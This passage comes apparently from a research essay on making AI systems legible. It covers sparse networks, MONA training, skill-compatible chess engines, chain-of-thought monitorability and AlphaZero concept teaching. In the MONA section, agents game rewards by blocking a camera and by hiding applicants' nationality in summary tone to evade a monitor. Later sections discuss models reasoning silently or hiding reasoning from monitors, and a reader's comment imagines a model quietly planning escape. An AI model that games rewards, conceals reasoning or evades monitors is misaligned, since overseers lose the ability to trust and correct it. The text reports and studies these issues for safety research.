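Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. In a task about nested lists, the model estimated nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close one bracket when it needed to close two. Their tests confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

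How much capability this costs depends on what the researchers hold fixed:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code.
- With the number of non-zero weights fixed, making the network larger improves both. The larger network has more freedom in where it puts its few connections.
- Training on more text makes the model better at predicting code, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

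A larger sparse network can therefore be both more capable and easier to follow than a smaller one. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A developer with a fixed budget would lose a lot of capability by choosing a sparse model.

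Better engineering could make sparse networks more efficient, but the researchers expect them never to match dense ones, and they rule out building the most capable models this way. They also had trouble keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A circuit that is 16 times smaller isn't necessarily 16 times easier to understand. The researchers spent about a day of work on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. In the nested-list circuit, the main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. More encouragingly, a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true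 of dense models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid the loss in performance. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert internal signals between the two. People could then study the sparse model while still using the dense one. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A test on a second task had a weaker effect.

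Like the translator, a bridge doesn't reduce the working model's performance, but it requires extra computation for a second model. The researchers suggest saving computation by limiting the second model to a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception. They also consider a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, no amount of computation would produce a simple circuit.

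### Plans that an overseer approves in advance

A model can be easy to read and still follow a plan whose purpose nobody sees. MONA, the training method in which an overseer rates each step without seeing its outcome, addresses this by restricting what the system learns to do. Farquhar and colleagues show how in one of their experiments.

An agent moves around a small grid containing two blocks and a hole. It is supposed to push one block into the hole, and the game ends when a camera detects the block there. Each block in the hole adds 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. But if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the game doesn't end when the other block goes in, so the agent can push both into the hole.

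Ordinary training teaches the agent to cheat in this way:

1. While trying out moves, the agent happens to block the camera. The move itself earns nothing and costs 0.01.
2. Some moves later, the agent scores twice.
3. Training passes credit for the extra point back to the earlier moves, including the one that blocked the camera.
4. The agent blocks the camera more often.

MONA removes the third step. Blocking the camera now earns only the move's own reward, −0.01, plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the move will be. If she sees no good reason to put a block there, she rates the move low, and the agent has no incentive to repeat it. The second point still reinforces the push that earned it, but it no longer reinforces blocking the camera beforehand.

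The same applies to longer plans, because nothing that happens later can make up for a poor rating. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the plan as cheating, or even suspect that there is a plan.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence rewards at later steps. But the agent might still stumble on a harmful plan whose steps all look good, or retain one from earlier training. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the answers its tests expect.

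In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided, from its own summary, whether to approve them. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. This let it score higher than any model could without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without that information. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

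MONA scored lower, but the points it lost were ones earned through discrimination, which the monitor was supposed to prevent. Similarly, the points it lost on the grid were ones earned by blocking the camera. In the programming experiment described earlier, MONA led to better programs. The measured loss can therefore overstate the real one. These experiments don't show how many good strategies MONA would miss, because none of the three tasks was designed to include a good strategy that an overseer couldn't recognise.

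Farquhar and colleagues show mathematically that a MONA agent could perform as well as any other agent if the overseer could estimate the value of every step perfectly. If her ratings instead reflect how well an expert would do by taking over after each step, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always takes the step with the best prospects, which the expert might not have chosen. The performance loss therefore comes from the limits of the overseer's foresight, and it shrinks as she gets better at judging steps.

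The researchers tested this on the grid by adding random errors to the ratings. With noisier ratings, the agent had to learn from rewards several steps ahead to do the task well. But the further ahead those rewards were, the more often it cheated. Even with very noisy ratings, the agent performed well without cheating when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead.

In the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the rating for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries again. An overseer could run into a similar problem if she tried to improve her ratings by looking at what happens next.

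The overseer could improve the ratings more safely by asking a team of researchers to assess a step, or by setting up a prediction market where people bet on how useful it will be. This allows more ambitious plans, because a plan then has to make sense to the team or the market instead of to her alone. But traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and not mention why. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the more the ratings depend on real outcomes, the higher the agent will score and the weaker the protection will be. They leave finding the best balance in realistic settings to others.

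### Chess engines for weaker partners

Leading chess programs beat every human player, but people who copy a program's move often can't follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) treats a move as easy to follow if a weaker player can take over afterwards and still do well, whether or not anyone explains the move.

One test of the idea used a form of tag-team chess. Each side has a strong player and a weak one who can't consult each other, and a coin toss before each move decides which of them plays it. The weak player was Maia, a program trained to imitate people at a chosen level, in this case roughly the 20th percentile on a popular chess website. The strong player to beat was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

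The researchers built three engines that allow for a weak partner. The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's judgement of positions. The expector looks two turns ahead and averages over who might be playing. The attuned engine is a copy of Leela trained further on tag-team games. In the results below, a draw counts as half a win, so 50% means the two sides are equal.

| Engine | Score in tag-team chess against Leela and Maia | Score in ordinary chess against Leela |
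|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three engines lost heavily to Leela when playing alone, but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because when Hamade and colleagues replaced the strong player with a second Maia, the team scored only 7.5%. The three engines also won at hand and brain, a second game in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move.

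The expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the Maia playing alongside the expector lost 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's side lost 4.21. The expector's own moves were therefore about a fifth of a point worse than Leela's, but its weak partner's moves were better than those of Leela's partner by four times as much.

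Small losses in strength add up when the engine plays alone. Under the usual chess rating formula, a score of 14% corresponds to a deficit of about 315 points. Hamade and colleagues put their version of Leela at around 3,050, so the expector would be rated roughly 2,700. Engine and human ratings aren't exactly comparable, but 2,700 is close to the level of leading grandmasters. The original engine was clearly superhuman, but the version adapted to a weak partner may not be.

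A variant of the attuned engine shows the same trade-off within one design. Training the engine only on Leela's moves in the tag-team games, and not on Maia's, raised its score in ordinary chess from 12.5% to 36.5% but lowered its score in tag-team chess from 55% to 52%.

Some of the engines' advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side, not from being easy to follow. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%. One that only tried to help its partner scored 57%, which is the better estimate of how much compatibility itself helped.

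The benefit also depended on how accurately the expector modeled its partner. Hamade and colleagues paired it with models of 23 individual players but had it plan for a generic player of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won convincingly with 18 of the 23. When its junior partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, a very different program, it scored only 44%. No people took part, so the experiment shows only that an engine can adapt to a program that imitates people. To adapt to a real person, it would probably need a good model of that person.

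Whether adapting the engine counts as a loss depends on who will use it. Someone who wants the strongest possible moves is better off with Leela, but a player who has to take over halfway through the game may do better with the weaker engine. For the same reason, overloaded reviewers may get more use out of a plainer result.

### Do these costs apply to discoveries?

The experiments mostly used tasks with known answers. The researchers had answer keys for the mathematics problems and wrote the Python tasks themselves. The chess experiment involved a superhuman engine, but the researchers measured whether a weak partner could continue the game, not whether anyone lost or learned a new idea. So there is no basis for saying that making a scientific AI legible would halve the number of discoveries it makes, or make each one 100 times more expensive.

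Making a system easier to follow could reduce its performance more on discoveries than on grade-school problems. A grade-school problem always has a short, clear solution, because someone wrote it for children to solve, so if a model fails to produce one, the training is at fault. A superhuman result might have no short explanation, and then better training wouldn't help. The methods also rely on knowledge that people wouldn't have about a real discovery. The prover-verifier games need correct answers for training, and Kirchner and colleagues hoped, but didn't test, that legibility learned on solved problems would carry over to unsolved ones.

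The performance loss could also be lower if the system has to be understandable only after it has learned the task. MONA restricts the search itself, whereas a translator or a bridge is applied after another model has learned to do the task. If the translation fails, people still have the result. Developers who want both discoveries and explanations have a good reason to let one model search freely and train another to explain, provided that the first can't do any harm while it searches. They would still have to check that the explanation gives the first model's real reasons.

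A board game would be a good way to measure the loss directly, because the score is exact and the best programs already play better than people. Researchers could train one Go program on results alone and another on professionals' ratings of each move, then compare how strong the two become and which good moves only the first one finds. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would probably miss move 37, but they did not run such a test. Their experiments covered only writing short programs, reviewing loan applications and moving two blocks on a grid.

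## Do models become harder to read as they improve?

Sparse networks, translators and approval in advance all make a system easier to follow, but each has drawbacks. Reasoning models are partly legible even though developers didn't design them to be. These language models write out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Overseers can read this text, called the chain of thought, or have a second AI model read it and flag anything suspicious.

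Reading an AI's reasoning can make sabotage much easier to catch. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis of a 2026 OpenAI model, includes a test in which Astra looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions, and 99% when it also saw their reasoning. Researchers call a system monitorable to the extent that overseers can use evidence such as its actions and reasoning to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

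### Why models write down their reasoning

In July 2025, about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes made the case for reading the reasoning that models write out. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), argues that models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems because of how a transformer works.

A transformer produces text one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, it passes information through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. An early layer can't use a late layer's result until the model has written something down and read it back. The text therefore serves as working memory in any long calculation where each step depends on the one before.

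As a simplification, suppose that each layer of a 100-layer network can do one step. A calculation of 80 steps can happen entirely inside the network, but one of 1,000 steps needs at least ten passes through the layers, and at least nine pieces of text to carry results from one pass to the next.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. The model could give words private meanings, though it learned to write from human text and mostly uses words as people do. Models also write out a good deal of reasoning they could have done without writing. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable than the need to write, since further training could remove it.

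The text is often surprisingly explicit. Models that cheated or obeyed malicious instructions have written things like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". One reason is that developers have usually rewarded only the final result, so training has not directly penalised models for stating bad intentions in the text. Overseers have also used the text to find out that a model had identified its task as a test, which makes the test a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour.

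But readable text may be incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The leading models at the time did well on both. A model's coverage could fall while its English stayed clear, and someone who read only the text would have trouble noticing.

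### What could make the reasoning less readable

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile, because it depends on how developers currently train and build models. They named four changes that could weaken it:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If training rewards only correct results, nothing keeps the reasoning in good English. Some earlier language models drifted away from it under such training, much as the solutions in the prover-verifier experiment became unintelligible when only correctness counted.
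- **Grading the reasoning.** Developers might reward reasoning that is shorter, tidier or less offensive. A model could then learn to write what scores well instead of what it actually uses.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that please people can change the reasoning too.
- **New architectures.** Some experimental models feed their internal states back into themselves without first turning them into words. They might not need to write any of their reasoning down.

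A model that knows overseers are reading its reasoning might also hide part of it on purpose.

Korbak and colleagues thought a developer might reasonably grade a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behavior and made it only slightly harder to monitor. They asked companies to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies would then be under pressure to make it look safe.

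### The price of readable reasoning

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tried to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. They used three kinds of test. In the first, they changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the change had affected the answer. In the second, the monitor had to say how the model had solved the problem, and in the third, whether the model's output had some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

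The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero. One that gets 90% of each right scores 81%.

Most leading models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had not made the reasoning much less informative.

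Guan and colleagues also found a way to make reasoning easier to monitor by using more computation. A large model that reasons briefly can often match a smaller model that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor because more of its work is in the text, but it uses more computation overall. As an invented example, suppose the large model needs four times as much computation per word and solves a problem in 1,000 words. If the smaller model takes 6,000 words, it uses one and a half times as much computation in total and gives the monitor six times as much to read.

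Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer is another legibility tax, but a developer can accept it without losing accuracy as long as the smaller model can do the task at all. On the hardest problems, it's possible that no smaller model is good enough, however long it reasons, and a developer who insisted on using one would not get the result. But the large model also has to reason at length on those problems, which makes it easier to monitor. The replacement is therefore most useful for moderately difficult tasks, which a large model can do with little written reasoning.

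### Reasoning without text

The argument that models have to write depends on how much they can do without writing. That amount has grown quickly.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two abilities that should make monitoring harder. One is the ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning. The other is controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what the written reasoning should contain.

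Unwritten reasoning improved as pretraining improved. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average loss in bits per piece of text)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

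draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. There is a plausible reason for it. Many texts state a problem and then give the answer without the working. To predict the answer well, a model has to do some of the working internally, so pretraining rewards it for reasoning without text.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured the same ability. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

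In one test, AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested reached only about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on 37 sets of tasks, covering much more than mathematics. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer immediately. Some of the results, next to those of the earlier GPT-5.5, were:

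| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

As a summary measure, the researchers estimated how long a person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of solving without writing out its reasoning. For GPT-5.5, this was about 3 minutes. For Astra, they think it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and they cite an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Earlier in the year, the median forecast from the same line of research was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

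The estimate for Astra is rough because the test was too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 task sets, so those sets provide little information about its limits. The unadjusted results on short-answer tasks gave an estimate of two and a half hours. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them. It was 9 minutes when they instead left out the sets that were too easy. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but the improvement is clear, because Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the sets.

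A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Astra succeeded 80% of the time only on much shorter tasks, about a minute and a half long with the imaginary tasks included. Writing steps down is still useful when a system has to get many of them right in a row.

Another result from the same analysis is less reassuring. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt. The numbers were unrelated to the problems and seem to have helped only by giving the network more places to compute. The amount of text around an answer may therefore be a poor guide to how much of the reasoning that text contains.

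### What still has to be written

Most discoveries take far more than forty minutes of a student's work. A model can't do the equivalent of weeks of work on a proof or an experiment in a single pass, so it has to write the results it carries forward somewhere in its text. Korbak and colleagues' argument therefore still applies to long research tasks.

Whether that is enough for safety depends on how much reasoning a harmful plan needs. In the discussion under the Astra analysis, one reader argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to find out how, and that a model could do this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour isn't enough for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are reasonably competent. Both may be right. A model can reason silently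 many times, but it can't easily connect those bursts into a long plan without writing something down, though a bad decision that needs only one burst might leave no trace.

Models also have difficulty controlling what they write over long stretches. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning was generally easy to read and monitor, and that the models controlled it less well the longer they reasoned. In AISI's December results, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain things out of their reasoning when told to, but 凤凰网 reports that they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that had been told to leave things out, so the results don't show how often models do it unprompted.

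OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and noted that its worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade monitoring. But The Stack reported that OpenAI's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with Astra doing significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most output lengths. Longer reasoning still helps overseers, but they now learn less from a given amount of it than they used to.

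### Capability or choice?

Part of this trend comes from models becoming more capable. Developers pretrain models to predict text better because that makes them better at almost everything, including reasoning without writing out the steps. No one has shown how to get the other improvements without that one.

Architecture is more clearly a choice. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing anything. In the simplified network described earlier, four loops through 100 layers would allow 400 steps in each pass. The 1,000-step calculation would then need only two pieces of text to connect its passes, instead of nine. If the report is right, better pretraining alone can't explain Astra's jump, and rival models might not make the same jump without a similar design.

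The effect of looping on monitorability may be hard to detect from a model's output. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared small looped models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount regardless of the number of loops, and neither the length of the reasoning nor the models' success rate explained the changes in monitorability. A developer who checked only that a new model still wrote plenty of reasoning could miss a decline in monitorability.

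Developers also choose what to reward. OpenAI tries to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in them.

Training can even reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. If a reader could predict the output just as well without the reasoning, the model gets no reward. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to fool one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative: one through training to shorten it, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on specially written documents. Monitorability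 improved in all three. The method also improved the detection of unsafe answers in models that hadn't been damaged first.

That is good evidence that developers can influence how much a model reveals. It doesn't show that they can do this with a model like Astra, which may need to write down much less of its reasoning. Training can encourage such a model to write its reasoning down anyway, but overseers would then be relying on a habit, which Korbak and colleagues considered the weaker of the two reasons to trust the text.

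So the ability to reason silently seems to follow largely from capability, while developers have more control over how far a model depends on it. A company that used this control, by giving up a looped design or using a smaller model that reasons for longer, might have to accept a weaker system or higher running costs while its competitors did not. Korbak and colleagues had foreseen this choice and suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that made reasoning unreadable. When OpenAI released Astra, two of their co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, took opposite sides in a public argument about it, as TNW (2026) reported.

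Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Tomek Korbak, then also at OpenAI, said that this monitoring "has no good substitute now". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes that other methods, including tools for reading a model's internal states, can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

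More data would help separate the effects of capability from those of design. draganover asks every leading developer to publish its models' perplexity together with how much they can do without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI has done. If two models predicted text equally well but one could do far more without written reasoning, the difference would probably come from architecture or later training, which the developer could have chosen differently.

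## Can experts learn what a superhuman system has discovered?

Overseers can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by playing against itself and never wrote down its reasoning. Its knowledge of the game is in the weights of its neural network and in the search it runs before each move, so people have to extract that knowledge before they can learn it.

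Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to find new concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to people. They describe the work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023). They call everything the machine knows M and everything people know H. The overlap is M ∩ H, and M − H is what the machine knows and people don't. M − H includes new ways of combining familiar ideas, but not strength that comes purely from computing speed. Their standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol.

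The overlap is large. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. But human concepts may describe some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers are therefore a sensible place to look for M − H, if it exists.

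### Extracting a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that AlphaZero represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a direction in the network's internal activity. Other researchers have found many concepts in neural networks this way, but the method will miss any that a network represents in a more complicated form.

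Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. If it had a reason for preferring that line of play, the positions along it should differ in some consistent way from those along the lines it rejected. The researchers look for the simplest vector that captures the difference:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺(t) is the network's internal activity t moves into the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the same for a rejected line, and v is the concept vector. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so in practice there has to be some minimum gap between the two sides.)

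Suppose the network described each position with three numbers. A position in the chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) and one in the rejected line gives (2, 1, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) scores them 5 and 1, separating them using only the second number. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers, and they compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

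To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used only positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 rating points, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.

The search produced many vectors, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Two filters reduced the number.

The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that illustrated it. The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of well-chosen positions taught it as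 much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested novelty. The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, fed both through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector by adding up patterns from one set or the other:

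novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The uᵢʰ are patterns from human games, the uᵢᵃ are patterns from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the amounts of each pattern in the best reconstruction of the concept. Each term measures the error left after reconstruction. If the error is 0.30 with human patterns and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.08. A positive score means that AlphaZero's patterns reconstruct the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive however many patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

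Of every 1,000 candidates, then, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty score is objective, but it is based on the games people play, which don't show everything they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions that call for it. The difference between the two sets of games was also modest. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and human games 7,857, about 5% fewer.

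### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
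3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each of them saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the first set twice. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The puzzles were split at random between the first and third phases.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
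| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. Either way, all four improved.

For one of the concepts, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn in front of the king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, that trades 9 points for 6, and White gets no immediate attack in return. But White stands better because the pawn move has left Black's king vulnerable, and without that move the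 same sacrifice would lose.

In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move so that it could then sacrifice a pawn sheltering its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say both puzzles involve using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, often by improving the pieces' positions. They admit that this may not fully capture the concept, and that it isn't obvious what makes the two puzzles examples of a single concept for AlphaZero. The grandmaster seems to have learned something that neither the researchers nor the grandmaster could state precisely.

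Across the study, scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The preprint describes in detail a second concept, which the grandmaster studying it failed to learn. The failures are hard to interpret. A concept may have been beyond the grandmaster, but the second set of puzzles may also have been harder, or the grandmaster may have started overthinking. Each phase had only four puzzles, so missing one through bad luck lowers the score by 25 percentage points.

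### What the scores can prove

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters knew that the answers tended to be strange, and they may simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level are less prone to it because they search for unobvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but a control would have been more convincing. When they taught the concepts to a weaker network, they compared the lessons with training on random positions. They could also have shown grandmasters random AlphaZero positions and tested whether lessons on a particular concept helped more.

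The sample is also very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But if 8 concepts improved, 3 stayed the same and 2 got worse, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be much below 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported. If teaching had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

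The researchers counted a solution as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's. This could understate what the grandmasters knew, because a different move may have been almost as good. According to the preprint, the researchers also marked the right move as wrong if the grandmaster's reasoning was wrong, so lucky guesses shouldn't explain much of the improvement. The grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often on selected puzzles, but nobody measured whether they also won more games.

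More fundamentally, the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. The study is therefore evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge beyond human play, but it doesn't show how much. We can't work that out from the 97.6% of concepts that the first filter removed, because some may have been impossible to teach, while others were probably familiar or useful in only one position.

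The grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. For an overseer, the later score may matter more than the improvement, because it shows that some of the best chess players in the world still disagreed with AlphaZero about half the time just after being taught the relevant ideas. These positions were unusually difficult, so the players would agree with it more often in ordinary games. But difficult positions are where a supervisor would most want to know whether a surprising move is brilliant or mistaken.

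### What a learner can reach with help

Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only the strongest human players could learn anything from M − H. They borrowed the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, which covers tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. A beginner would learn little from the queen sacrifice, because she first has to understand why a pawn move can endanger a king. A grandmaster already understands this and can concentrate on what is new in the sacrifice.

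Once a player has learned one concept, they may be able to learn another that depends on it. So a failed lesson doesn't prove that the player could never learn an idea, since a few intermediate lessons might have been enough.

Unaided performance is therefore also a poor guide to how much someone could learn to supervise. Suppose two players each solve 3 of 12 puzzles alone. After the same lesson, one solves 8 and the other still solves 3. They looked equally able before the lesson, but its ideas were within only the first player's zone. The study's grandmasters can't be compared in this way because they received different concepts.

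The teachability filter uses a similar idea, with a network as the student. The student was a version of AlphaZero from late enough in training to play good chess, but it had not yet learned the concept. It is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Because it had the same architecture as its teacher and had started learning the game in the same way, it might easily absorb something that would mean nothing to a human. It might also fail to learn an idea that a person could grasp through a comparison or a verbal explanation.

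Puzzles with solutions are a basic form of teaching, and the grandmasters had limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. Professional Go players have been able to do something close to this since 2017, when strong programs became freely available.

### What happened to professional Go

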